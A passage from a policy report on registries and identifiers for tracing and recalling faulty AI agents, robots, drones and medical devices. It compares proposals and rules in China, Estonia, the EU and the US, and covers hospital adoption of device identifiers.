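Hadfield and colleagues propose a different compromise, the pairwise pseudonymous identifier. The agent registers with a third party, which records the person or company responsible for it. Services then see only a pseudonym. "Pairwise" ordinarily means that each service receives a different one, so a bank and an online shop cannot tell by comparing records that they deal with the same agent. If the agent causes harm, the third party can link the pseudonym to the person or company responsible.

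They compare the pseudonym to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the authorities identify the car's owner. The design is more private than the comparison suggests, because everyone who sees a car sees the same plate and can note where it goes.

A service could choose how much to check: for a trivial request it might ignore identity, for a larger one it might confirm only that a pseudonym exists, and before a big transfer it might ask for details of the agent's permissions. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data in escrow and release it only through due process of law. Hadfield and colleagues believe companies could start with existing and proposed standards, without new legislation. So far the design is an outline from a two-day workshop in August 2026.

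Pseudonyms make it harder to notice a defect. If copy 83017 misbehaves at five services under five pseudonyms, each service sees a single incident and only the registry can connect them. Hiding the instance number but leaving the version visible would partly solve this. Five banks could then see that their payments on forged invoices all came from agents running version 4.2, and since 100,000 agents run that version, the banks would learn little about any one owner. Owners lose this protection if only a few customers use their version.

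The registry is also one more organisation that people must trust. It holds the identity behind every pseudonym, so one break-in could expose all of them. Chan and colleagues raise the same concern about deployers' internal records, and add that overreaching governments could demand them. Escrow divides the information between two organisations, but somebody still has to decide which requests are lawful, and a request that is lawful in one country may be an abuse in another. The registry might also find out which services each agent uses. If a pharmacy asks it to confirm that a pseudonym exists, the request reveals that the agent's owner uses that pharmacy. Services could avoid this by checking signed credentials themselves, although they might then accept one that the issuer had recently cancelled.

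A registry could also be careless or corrupt. Under Drake's proposed design, anyone who stole a registrar's signing key could forge credentials for every agent the registrar had enrolled. Competing registries would limit the damage from any one failure, but a regulator would have to contact all of them to find every copy of version 4.2.

A regulator could sometimes issue a recall without anyone opening the pseudonyms. It could send the notice to the registry, which could forward it to the owners of version 4.2 without disclosing their names. The regulator would then have to trust the registry's report that the notice had reached them all, unless it had the power to inspect the registry's records or contact a sample of owners itself.

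## Registries of software agents

A registry can forward a recall notice only to the owners it has on file. Owners tend to register when the law requires it or when they would lose something by not registering. Neither condition yet applies to most software agents. As of early December 2026, a business in China, Estonia or the rest of the EU can run the purchasing agent without registering it anywhere.

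### China's identity codes

China has gone furthest towards a national registry. Its market regulator released GB/Z 185-2026, a set of national standards for connecting agents, on 26 June 2026. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains the seven parts, including one on identity codes, one on registration and credentials, and others on how agents describe their abilities, find each other and use tools. The aim is partly commercial, since agents from different vendors often can't work together and companies pay a lot to connect them.

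If an agent passes an initial check, a "registration service provider" opens an account, assigns the agent a unique code and issues credentials. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

Suspending an agent's credential could be useful in a recall. Other agents that check the credential's status would refuse to deal with a suspended purchasing agent, even if its owner ignored every recall letter. However, the agent would keep running and could still pay fraudsters through a bank that didn't check.

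The ministry's explanation does not make clear whether "one single agent" means a product or a running copy. If it means a product, all 100,000 copies of the purchasing agent could share a code, and suspending that code would stop them all. If it means a copy, the registry would also need to record the version. The explanation also doesn't specify who may look up the person or company behind a code, so a bank might confirm that an agent is genuine without learning whom to contact about it.

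Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reports that a ceremony in Beijing in July marked the first batch of codes, and that agents in key industries had received more than 2,000 in total. This is an official figure, not an independent count, because Yicai takes its report from the state broadcaster CCTV. The total is also small, since the purchasing agent alone would use 50 times as many codes if every copy needed its own.

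Registration is voluntary for now. *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, from SESEC, an office that monitors Chinese standards for European organisations, describes the standard's seven parts as guiding documents. China's standards administration plans to make the identity code mandatory once pilot organisations have tested it and reported back. SESEC warns that any agent operating in China, including a foreign company's, may then need a code. Until the code is mandatory, the main disadvantage of not registering an agent is that agents following the standard may refuse to interact with it.

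Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom were in the first group of pilot participants in December 2025, according to Ma in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*. Ma counts eight documents, while the ministry lists seven.

The codes fit into a wider policy. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued guidelines on agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* argues that this was China's first policy to treat agents as a separate subject, and that earlier AI rules mainly covered content, data and models. The guidelines include a plan for a national registration platform that would give agents digital IDs, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. High-risk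 sectors such as healthcare and public safety would also face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors would regulate themselves. If the platform recorded software versions, officials could use it to find the agents affected by a recall.

Someone looking up an agent might have to search more than one registry. In October the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute, started a trial of its own identity network for agents. Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* reports that the network offers registration, identity checks and agent lookup, and that developers, telecoms companies and universities can apply to join. Humanoid robots have a separate 29-digit code, described in Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026). An agent listed in two networks under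 different codes could look like two agents, unless the networks exchanged records.

### Estonia's agent code

Estonia plans to give AI agents their own identification numbers because an agent usually logs in as its owner and can then do everything the owner can. That is a serious problem in Estonia, where the 1.3 million residents use digital identities to see a doctor, sign documents and even marry. Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced the plan in June 2026, with the stated purpose of letting people limit what an agent may do and check what it has done. *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026) explains that an agent has to borrow a person's credentials because existing law gives it no way to authenticate itself, sign or take responsibility. An agent with its own identity might be able to read its owner's phone bill without having access to their medical records.

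In September, Liina Vahtras, now the economy minister, made a broader case for registration in *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (2026), presenting it as a way to close an "accountability gap" in business use.

The draft that reached ministries in October is much narrower than the first plan, which would have allowed people and companies to register several agents each. The draft allows only individuals to register, with one agent each. The government would see how this works before deciding whether to go further. Daily Baltic writes that the draft would let people register an agent, which suggests that registration would be optional. People who didn't register their agent would presumably keep letting it use their own login.

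Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. No ministry had approved it by the deadline. The State Chancellery was the only government body to approve it.

Cybernetica's development manager, Arne Ansper, objects that a registered agent is no safer than an unregistered one unless it can also prove its identity and sign as securely as a person with an Estonian ID card. If an owner gives an agent broad authority over a bank account and the agent signs with a password stored in a file, a thief who could not forge the owner's ID-card signature could steal the password and use the agent's authority instead. Registration might increase this risk if it led services to trust the agent more.

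Vahtras replies that the code is meant to help people distinguish themselves from software acting in their name, not to give an agent its own identity. Vahtras sees the sharing of card details with agents as a reason for the state to step in.

That would be a modest benefit when a customer disputes a payment, because the bank could check whether the customer or the agent had ordered it. But the answer is reliable only if the agent can't use the customer's login and nobody else can use the agent's code, which is the protection Ansper finds missing. The minister also promised less than the prime minister did in June, since a label that distinguishes a person from an agent does not by itself limit what the agent can do.

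The register would help little in a recall of the purchasing agent, because businesses couldn't join it. Even for personal agents, the code identifies the owner, not the software. If a flight-booking agent began buying the wrong tickets, the authorities could find the owner of any agent whose code appeared in a complaint, but they couldn't list the product's other users unless the register also recorded which product each owner used.

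### The EU database of high-risk systems

Under the EU's AI Act, whether a product must be registered depends on its use. Article 49 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops it, to register itself and the system before selling the system or putting it into service. Public authorities that use such a system must also register, but private businesses don't have to.

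Article 71 requires the European Commission to set up and maintain the database. The provider enters its name and contact details, the system's trade name and identifying reference, its purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and the countries where it is available. The entry also shows whether the system is on the market, no longer on the market, or recalled. Most entries will be public, but those for systems used in policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section. Providers of systems for critical infrastructure register at the national level.

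Providers must keep their entries up to date. A provider that fails to register risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers also have a commercial reason to comply, because the Act bars public authorities from using a high-risk system that they find is missing from the database.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules for the uses listed in the Act until 2 December 2027, so the database cannot yet help with a recall.

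Most agents will fall outside it even then. The list covers uses such as choosing job applicants, marking exams, assessing a person's creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits, but not paying invoices or booking flights. The purchasing agent's developer would not have to register it, although a fault could cost its customers millions.

The same agent can also become high-risk when a customer puts it to a new use. If a business tells a general office agent to rank job applicants, the Act can treat that business as the provider, with the duty to register. A small company may not realise that one new instruction has this effect, and the original developer may never hear of the new use.

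A registered system has one entry, no matter how many copies are running. If a recruitment agent turned out to reject qualified applicants, a regulator could identify the provider within minutes but would have to ask it which employers used the agent. The recall would then depend on the provider's customer list, as a car recall would if only the manufacturer had records of who owned its cars.

### How complete earlier registers were

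Governments have kept public registers of algorithms for several years, and compliance with them gives some idea of how many owners would register their agents. In the UK, public bodies use a standard form to describe the algorithmic tools that help them make decisions. The government made the form compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but the website that publishes these forms had only 33 records by January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

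The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022 but did not at first require government bodies to use it. In 2024 the country's audit office asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using or developing. They named 433, of which only 5%, or about 22, were in the register. An official searching the register for a faulty product would have missed almost all of the systems they named.

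China's experience was different because companies had to file to operate. Since March 2022, services whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file details with the internet regulator within ten working days of launch. The regulator published a first list of 30 algorithms that August. It later extended filing to public generative AI services, 346 of which had completed filing by the end of March 2025. Companies give the regulator a security self-assessment, while the public sees a much shorter description.

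The Chinese filing totals don't show what share of services filed. Likewise, the 2,000 agent codes in China don't show coverage without an estimate of how many agents are running in the industries concerned. The Dutch figure is better evidence of coverage because the auditors asked about both registered and unregistered systems.

It is harder to tell whether the registers were useful. The counts do not show how often citizens or journalists read the entries, or whether reading one ever led to a correction.

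Agents would be harder to register than these algorithms. A ministry typically buys a system after months of planning, whereas an employee can start an agent in a minute. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the use of agents without the organisation's approval is widespread, and directors often don't know about it. An honest company could register every agent it knew about and still leave out many that its staff were using.

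### Requiring more from riskier agents

The legal scholar Kevin Werbach proposes tiered registration for agents, modelled on company law. A single set of requirements would be too demanding for a flight-booking assistant or too lax for an agent that moves a company's money. Under company law in many countries, a person can start trading alone with little paperwork, a limited company must register and name its directors, and a company listed on a stock exchange must also publish audited accounts.

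If agents followed the same pattern, a personal assistant that only reads a calendar might need no entry. The purchasing agent might need a named owner, a version number and a contact who can stop it. An agent trading on financial markets might also need an outside audit. However, an agent can change tier in seconds. A company must go through a formal process to list its shares, but a user can turn a calendar assistant into a purchasing agent by connecting it to a bank account. The tiers would work better if they depended on an agent's permissions, because the bank that grants access could then ask for proof of registration.

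Company law also gives people a reason to register. The owners of a limited company normally lose only what they invested if it fails, and they get this protection only by registering. Agents' owners would need a comparable incentive, such as access to services that unregistered agents can't use. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that organisations should admit only registered agents. Chan and colleagues would instead let agents without an ID keep using services, partly to protect privacy. The stricter rule would probably fill a registry much faster, but it would shut out people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. It would also give whoever runs the registry the power to exclude an agent from much of the economy.

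Until March 2024 the UK's company registrar had little power to reject suspicious filings, and fraudsters set up companies with invented directors or strangers' addresses. An agent registry that accepted any name without checking it would have the same problem, and automated sign-ups could create false entries much faster than people can.

Compulsory registration is simplest inside an organisation that controls its own network. Doug Cossa, the chief information officer for the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system for agents in August 2026. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports Cossa's view that agents have upset "Zero Trust", the security principle that no user or device should get access automatically. Agencies used to give each user as little access as possible, but they now give agents everything they need to work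 independently. Agencies still lack a shared way to identify agents, so one agency may not be able to tell what another's agent is or what it should be allowed to do.

Cossa's office has paid for a shared identity service and planned to start testing tools in autumn. Agencies could enforce registration by refusing network access to any agent without an identity. No national registry can do this to an agent on a private laptop. Such a registry would help agencies correct their own agents, but the public would presumably have no access to it, so outsiders could not check that the corrections had been made.

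### What an entry leaves out

Suppose every copy of the purchasing agent had an accurate entry. A bank that looked up copy 4.2:83017 would find the business that owns it, the deployer that runs it and a status of "active". If the agent started paying fraudsters instead of real suppliers, the entry would stay the same until somebody noticed the fault and told the registry.

A more detailed entry would not solve this. The Chinese standard includes descriptions of what each agent can do, which help other agents choose one for a task. But each agent's operators maintain its description, which covers what the agent is meant to do. The purchasing agent's description would probably include matching invoices to orders, which version 4.2 does on most days.

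Owners may not know how well their own systems work. The Dutch auditors found that for about a third of the AI systems in use, government organisations didn't know whether the system performed as expected. A reader would have learned little about whether those systems worked even if all of them had been in the register.

A registry entry, like a credential, can go out of date if a deployer upgrades the agent and is slow to report it. The deployer's software could report each change automatically, which would prevent honest delays but not false reports.

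The name in a registry entry also doesn't settle who is liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering each agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or company, with machine-readable legal terms that software checks whenever the agent acts. These checks could block a payment above the agreed limit. They would not stop an agent with permission to pay €400 from paying a forged invoice for that amount, and a court might still have to divide the blame among the companies behind the agent.

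Evidence of what an agent is doing has to come from sources outside the registry, such as bank records, customers' complaints or serious-incident reports. If an investigator traces payments on forged invoices to version 4.2 of an agent, they can use the registry to find the other businesses that run that version, as long as the entries record the version and the deployers have kept them current.

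## Registries of robots and drones

A robot is easier to keep track of than an AI purchasing agent because it is a physical object. Its manufacturer can engrave a serial number on the frame, somebody has bought it, and it can be in only one place at a time. Nobody can quickly copy it, so the number of machines to recall doesn't grow during a recall. If a delivery robot knocks down a visitor in a hospital corridor, an inspector can read the serial number and ask the hospital where it got the robot.

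The software that controls a robot's movements can change overnight while the robot's identifying number stays the same. A registry that lists only the physical machines can therefore be complete without showing which of them have a fault.

### China's code for humanoid robots

On 22 May 2026 a standards committee under China's industry ministry launched a national platform for registering humanoids, which are robots built roughly in human form. It also published a standard that gives each one a 29-character code. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) sets out the order of the characters:

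| Characters | Content | Use in a recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country of origin | Tracing robots sold abroad |
| 3–6 | Manufacturer | Finding the company that must act |
| 7–12 | Product model | Listing every robot of the affected design |
| 13–29 | Serial number | Picking out one robot |

The model and serial number serve much the same purpose as the two halves of a medical device's code. An official quoted by 陈 (2026), in *2.8万台机器人有“身份证号”了*, said that agreeing on the format was harder than designing it because the leading manufacturers already had their own numbering systems. The committee consulted more than 50 of these manufacturers and left room in the code for their existing numbers.

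That may help explain why the platform covered more than 100 companies, about 200 models and more than 28,000 robots on its first day. *Humanoid robots in China's Hubei to get life-cycle tracing ID numbers* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites an industry report that counted more than 140 Chinese manufacturers, which together shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025. So the platform had issued codes for about twice as many robots as the whole Chinese industry shipped that year. Its coverage is probably wide, although the total must include machines from other years and the launch figures don't give the share of working robots that have a code. Xinhua reported in June that the manufacturer Unitree had connected all its machines.

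Besides codes, the platform is meant to hold a record of each robot's repairs and the kinds of work it has done, the head of operations at a robotics centre in Hubei province told Chen and Liu. Users could also see joint wear, battery condition and accuracy of movement in real time. If the same knee joint wore out too soon in several hundred robots, someone comparing their records might notice the defect before one of them fell on a person.

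An outsider could make that comparison only with access to the readings. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) describes a passer-by scanning a robot with a phone to learn its manufacturer, model and production date. A week later, Beijing Daily wrote that dedicated "ID cards" were still to come. An injured passer-by could learn from a working scan which company to complain to, but not whether the same model had hurt anyone else.

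### From a standard to a draft rule

The code began as a group standard, which Chinese industry associations issue and companies adopt voluntarily, although Xinhua describes the rule as "no code, no market access". Guangming Daily reported in June that mandatory standards were still in development. In August the ministry published a broader plan for humanoid standards, which includes rules for unique identifiers and aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua.

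The ministry moved closer to a binding rule on 5 November 2026, when it published draft measures on identification codes for robots of every kind, including industrial and service robots. The public had until 5 December to comment. The draft relies on an unfinished national standard for the format of the code. The standard is nominally voluntary, but companies would in effect have to follow it once a regulation required it.

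Under the ministry's proposal, a manufacturer would apply for codes through an online platform and put one on every robot before it left the factory. The code would have to appear in at least three forms: digital, human-readable and machine-readable. It would last for the robot's lifetime, and nobody should be able to erase or alter it. The manufacturer would then have 20 working days to report which codes it had used, so a robot could be at work for almost a month before an official could find it in the register.

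The draft also limits the number of codes a company can apply for each year, generally to three times its previous year's output unless it can document a need for more. The platform would cancel any code issued in one year that the manufacturer had not reported as used by the end of the following January. These rules would make it harder to stockpile genuine, unused codes and attach them to unregistered machines.

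The new code has four parts, for the manufacturer, the product description, the serial number and "other" information. It doesn't quite match the humanoid format, which starts with a country, so some manufacturers may have to change their numbering again. Manufacturers would only have to file their own serial numbers for robots sold before the measures take effect.

Both systems depend heavily on the manufacturer, which knows who first bought a robot but may not know who has it now. US carmakers can find current owners through state registration records, because a car's new owner has to register it. The humanoid standard applies to users and recyclers as well as manufacturers and sellers, according to Jiang in *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID*. But if a warehouse sold ten robots to a restaurant chain without telling anyone, a recall letter would probably go to the warehouse.

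The humanoid standard requires a manufacturer that finds a common defect or safety hazard to recall the robots immediately and update their entries, as 陈 reports. The committee's chairman, Xie Shaofeng, told Xinhua that without reliable real-time data it is hard to tell whether an accident came from a defect or from how someone used the robot. The Hubei centre expects to use the code to look up a broken robot's logs and determine who is liable. The officials described plans and did not name a recall or fault investigation that had used the code, so its value in a recall is still unproven.

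### The same robot after an update

Under the standard, a repairer who replaces a key part of a humanoid must get authorisation, link the code to the robot again and retest the robot, according to Xinhua. Neither Xinhua nor 陈 describes a similar procedure for new control software, which could change the robot's behaviour far more than a new wrist would. Yu Xiuming, whose institute helped organise the drafting, does list algorithm upgrades among the situations in which companies can blame each other after an accident.

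It is doubtful that the register records the software version. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reports that a robot's record includes its "software training history", but the Chinese accounts of the standard don't mention this. Even a full training history might not show which version is currently installed. The November draft has no separate part for software, though the ministry may intend to put it under "other".

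Suppose a company has sold 3,000 delivery robots of one model to hospitals. It releases an update that makes them misjudge distances on shiny floors, and 1,200 robots have installed it by the time the first visitor is hurt. A regulator can use the model code to list all 3,000 robots, but only the company knows which 1,200 have the update. Stopping every robot of that model would take 1,800 unaffected robots out of service.

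A search by manufacturer or model could also be too narrow. If the company bought its vision software from a supplier, other manufacturers' robots may have the same fault, and the search would miss them. Finding them would require a list of each robot's components, like the bill of materials proposed for agents.

The gap matters again once the company has a remedy. The company might correct the robots overnight, as robotaxi companies do in some recalls, but each robot would keep the same 29 characters. An inspector who could see only the register couldn't tell a corrected robot from one that was still dangerous.

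A manufacturer can substantially change what a drone does by updating its software. For years DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used software to stop its drones from entering restricted airspace near places such as airports. In January 2025 it replaced most of those blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot could dismiss, arguing that responsibility belonged with the pilot. A drone with the updated software could then enter airspace from which it had previously been blocked. Its serial number and registration stayed the same, so the registration would not have shown whether the old limits still applied.

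A register could close much of this gap by listing the current software version next to the robot's permanent code, with a dated history of changes. A platform that receives live battery readings could presumably receive a version number too. A regulator who doubted the reported number would need a check inside the robot, such as measured boot.

### Drones in the United States

The US drone register is much older than the Chinese platform. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began registering small drones in December 2015. In May 2017 an appeals court struck down the registration requirement for hobbyists, because Congress had barred the FAA from making rules for model aircraft. Congress restored the requirement that December. Owners now have to register any drone that weighs more than 250 grams or that they fly for work.

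The register had more than 1 million drones by December 2024, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). Like China's total of 28,000 robots, this figure does not show the compliance rate. It also does not show how many drones Americans own, since a hobbyist can use one registration number for several.

A registration number on a drone's shell is of little use to someone watching the drone from the ground, so the FAA introduced Remote ID, which requires most registered drones to broadcast an identifier by radio during flight. The broadcast also includes the drone's position, height and speed, and the location of the pilot or the take-off point. Pilots had to comply from September 2023, but the FAA delayed enforcement until March 2024 because the add-on transmitters for older drones were hard to get.

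Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can pick up a drone's Remote ID signal. The signal doesn't contain the owner's name, which the FAA keeps in its register and can give to the police. This resembles the pseudonyms that Hadfield and colleagues propose for AI agents, except that Remote ID also shows bystanders where the pilot is standing. A drone racer and a retailer challenged the Remote ID rule as an unlawful search, and a federal appeals court rejected their case in July 2022.

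Police had trouble identifying a drone's owner from its Remote ID signal. In June 2024, nine months after the compliance date, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the state, local and tribal police forces it interviewed knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. An officer who received a drone's identifier on a phone would still have had to ask the FAA for the owner's details. The FAA was building a system to let police look up these details themselves, but it had no plan or date for releasing it.

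The federal government has since tried to make the signal more useful. A June 2025 executive order directed the FAA to move towards giving police automatic, real-time access to the personal details linked to it. On 9 November 2026 the Department of Transportation announced a joint process for federal agencies to assess and deploy equipment that can detect, track, disable or take over unauthorised drones. *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in early December the Justice Department clarified which detection tools police can use without breaking surveillance law. The approved ways of stopping a drone are still limited, so an officer who identifies one may have to find the pilot and ask them to land it.

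Remote ID works best on people who intend to obey the rules. Somebody planning to drop drugs into a prison can build a drone without a transmitter or disable the transmitter on an existing drone. A missing signal isn't proof of bad intent either, because some drones are too light to need Remote ID and others may legally fly without it at approved sites. Newsweek notes that most drone activity is legal, and that the authorities struggle to distinguish legal flights from careless or hostile ones.

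The signal can also fail to identify the drone that sends it. A hobbyist may move one add-on transmitter between several drones, in which case the broadcast identifies the transmitter and not the aircraft. The US rule doesn't require messages to be cryptographically signed, so a receiver can't easily tell a real identifier from a copied one.

For a recall, the FAA's register would be more useful than the broadcast. It can link a drone's make, model and serial number to its owner's postal and email addresses, so the FAA could help a manufacturer warn people about a battery that catches fire. A software fault would be harder to handle, because neither the register nor the required broadcast shows which software a drone is running. The warning would have to go to every registered owner of the model, including those who had never installed the faulty update.

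## What unique identifiers did for medical devices

Medical devices have a more detailed code than drones. A pacemaker lead, the wire that connects a pacemaker to the heart, leaves the factory with a unique device identifier (UDI) that can show its model, lot and serial number. US law requires the manufacturer to put the code on the package but has not required the hospital that implants the lead to record it. If the manufacturer later recalls that lot, the code may be missing from both the patient's record and the recall notice, in which case staff have to search by hand.

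### From the factory to the stockroom

Congress ordered a national system of unique device identifiers (UDIs), and FDA (2013) issued the rule that created it. The company named on the label must put the UDI on the label and the package, in plain text and in a machine-readable form such as a barcode. According to FDA's summary of the rule, the company must also send product information to the Global Unique Device Identification Database (GUDID), which anyone can search for free.

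GUDID describes products, not individual units. A doctor can use it to check whether a patient with a certain model of lead can safely have an MRI scan. The database doesn't show which hospital bought a particular lead or which patient has it.

Wilson, Tcheng and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Patient Safety Surrounding Medical Devices*, report that manufacturers now put a UDI on the vast majority of implants and of moderate- and high-risk devices. However, the FDA has no authority to make hospitals record the codes. Once a device leaves the factory, whether its code is passed on depends mostly on people who have no legal duty to do so.

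| Step | Who would record the code | Legal duty in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Label and package | Manufacturer | Yes |
| GUDID | Manufacturer | Yes, for the part that identifies the model |
| Stock system | Hospital | None |
| Operating room scan | Hospital | None |
| Health record | Hospital | None until 2027, then a yes-or-no statement about implants |
| Insurance claim | Hospital and insurer | None, and the standard format has no field for it |
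| Recall notice | Manufacturer | No explicit duty as of 2021 |

A hospital can first store a device's UDI when the box arrives. Strain (2021), in *Streamlining the medical device recall process with UDIs*, recommends that hospitals add the half of the UDI that identifies the company and model to their master list of the products they order. A hospital can then tell whether it buys a recalled product. To find the boxes from one faulty lot, it also needs to store the other half, usually in a separate inventory system because the stock changes constantly. The most developed systems also warn staff who try to reorder a recalled item.

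### The scan in the operating room

A nurse scans the package, and the software copies the code into the record of the operation, which connects the code to a patient. To find out why so few hospitals did this, Wilson and colleagues held 24 interviews in 2018 at ten health systems (groups of hospitals under one management) that already recorded UDIs for implants in their operating rooms or heart departments.

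Some packages had several barcodes, and staff couldn't tell which one to scan, while other scans simply failed. Small implants that arrive sterilised, such as orthopaedic screws, often had no scannable code. One interviewee described telling nurses that they wouldn't be able to scan everything. The nurses asked, "What good is this to me?" and walked out.

Many interviewees thought manufacturers did only what the rule required, printing a barcode without considering how a nurse would use it. Software suppliers were slow to make changes, often charged a lot for them, and tended to fix a problem for only one customer when every hospital had it. Hospital staff usually worked on unique device identifiers on top of their normal jobs. One interviewee pointed out that a hospital faced no penalty if it never scanned anything.

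The hospitals found ways around some of these obstacles. A few required suppliers, in their purchasing contracts, to deliver barcodes that scan, and one built a phone app for staff to report failures. Because the researchers deliberately chose hospitals that had succeeded, their study is good evidence of the obstacles hospitals face but much weaker evidence of which ones stop other hospitals from starting.

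### How often the code reaches the patient's record

Dhruva, Ridgeway and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring unique device identifier implementation and use for real-world evidence*, come closest to measuring how often health systems record unique device identifiers (UDIs). In 2021 they surveyed eight US health systems and interviewed 35 of their staff. Three systems recorded UDIs for implants in at least one department, one was setting this up, and four did it very little or not at all.

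The true national share was probably lower at the time, and the researchers call their sample a likely best case. All eight systems belonged to a research network that studies devices using hospital data, so they had more reason than most to want UDIs. Some systems that declined to take part said they had nothing to share because they hadn't adopted UDIs.

All eight used record software from the same supplier, Epic, so the software is unlikely to explain why three had succeeded and four had not. To win federal certification, record software had to be able to store the UDIs of a patient's implants, according to *Implantable device list* (2024) from ONC, the federal office that sets standards for health software. Hospitals therefore had a field for the code but were not required to fill it in.

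Newer evidence is thinner but similar. An assessment by GS1 US, a barcode standards organisation, found that most manufacturers now print the codes but hospitals don't scan them consistently, according to Healthcare Packaging's *Top 10 Articles of 2025, #4*. Researchers still work around the gap. For *Real-world data to support post-market safety and performance of embolization coils*, a study of small coils that doctors use to block blood vessels, a team in Indiana looked up model and catalogue numbers in GUDID and on the manufacturer's website, then searched a hospital group's implant log for them.

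The problem also exists outside the United States. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Preliminary feasibility assessment of CDM-based active surveillance*, checked how one South Korean hospital's records identified 155 kinds of device that had harmed patients or might. Nurses entered barcode data for 41 of them. Another 50 appeared only as insurance codes, and 10 only as a model name stored with a medical image. The records didn't directly identify the other 54.

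### When the record and the database don't match

A number in the record helps only if a computer can find it and match it to a product. *Assessment of Extractability and Accuracy of Electronic Health Record Data* (Giori, Radin and colleagues, 2021) tested this on hip replacements in US veterans' hospitals from 2000 to 2017. Staff had typed manufacturers' part numbers into a free-text box. The researchers wrote software to extract the numbers and look them up in GUDID, to which they had added many older parts. A surgeon then checked 100 randomly chosen operations by hand.

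Those operations involved 391 major parts. The surgeon found a correct part number in the record for 352 of them. The software extracted 322, matched 288 to the right GUDID entry, and correctly identified 283, or 72% of the total. It identified every major part in only about half of the operations.

Most of the causes were mundane. Staff had put the number in the wrong record, added stray characters, or mistyped it. Some old parts were in neither GUDID nor the researchers' additions. Three parts dropped out because the two sources differed in capitalization. Scanning would prevent many of these errors. The results improved over time, and from 2014 the software could identify 80% to 95% of the parts used each year.

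GUDID also has faults. Wilson and colleagues' interviewees complained of errors, inconsistencies and missing details, and one hospital was asking its suppliers for product data to check against the database. One interviewee who had noticed mismatches still found the database useful. Choi and colleagues found that the manufacturer's catalogue and GUDID listed the same artificial hip parts under different brand names, and that one model on the Korean regulator's list was not in GUDID. These observations are too scattered to calculate an error rate from.

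### What hospitals gained by scanning

A recall search can be very fast when the device's UDI is in the patient's record. A staff member at one health system remembered three recalls in which colleagues had to read through hundreds of patient records to find the affected parts, then contact the people who had them. Duke University Health System began scanning implants in its heart departments and later faced recalls of two pacemaker leads. Dhruva, Ross and Wilson (2022), in *Achieving Unique Device Identifiers in Real World Data Sources*, quote an account of how Duke found the patients. Someone spent a couple of minutes writing a query for every record that contained the lead's UDI, and the results came back almost at once.

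This is strong evidence that scanning speeds up the search. It doesn't show how many of the patients Duke reached, or how many got the treatment they needed. The query also couldn't find patients whose leads were implanted at another hospital, unless Duke had a record of the device.

Hospitals seldom adopted UDIs for recalls alone. They also wanted to bill accurately, reorder stock on time and use products before they expired. Dhruva, Ridgeway and colleagues found that these practical benefits persuaded managers, while researchers who argued from the scientific value of the data often failed to, and one was told, in effect, to come back with a large grant.

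Implant registries collect details of operations from many hospitals, so they can compare how long each model lasts and follow patients who change hospitals. Australia's joint replacement registry captures more than 97.8% of the country's joint replacements. In the American registry, 98% of the cases that hospitals submit have usable part numbers, but Giori and colleagues note that the share of US hip replacements it covers is unknown.

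The veterans' study suggests that incomplete records can still identify the worst products, even when they badly understate how many patients were harmed. The two worst hip sockets in its data were the DePuy ASR, which the manufacturer recalled in 2010, and the Zimmer Durom, which left the market in 2008. Both were already known to be bad when the researchers looked back at them, and spotting a new bad product is harder. About 85% of the ASR sockets seemed to last ten years, compared with 54% to 57% in national registries abroad. The records probably missed many failures because veterans had the implants replaced at hospitals outside the system.

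### A duty for US hospitals from 2027

The United States has begun to close the gap at hospitals. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, issued a rule on 31 July that it summarises in *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). The rule adds a UDI measure for implants to a Medicare programme on electronic records, starting with the 2027 reporting period. Under the proposal FDA described in April, a hospital would report, yes or no, whether it had used certified software to capture the complete UDI of every implant that must have one.

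The FDA still can't order hospitals to scan device identifiers, but Medicare can pay them less. According to HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), a hospital that fails the records programme loses three-quarters of the "market basket", the yearly allowance for rising costs. That allowance is 3.2% for 2027. At that rate, the hospital would lose 2.4 percentage points of Medicare's payment rates, more than the whole 2.3% increase hospitals are due to get.

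The UDI question is only one item in that programme, and a yes-or-no answer tells Medicare little. If the question is read literally, a hospital that scanned 99 of 100 implants would have to answer no, just like one that scanned none. A "yes" wouldn't tell Medicare which patients had a recalled lead. The measure also leaves out devices that are not implants, such as bedside drug pumps. Its main effect may be to get hospitals to buy scanners and train staff, which most had not done.

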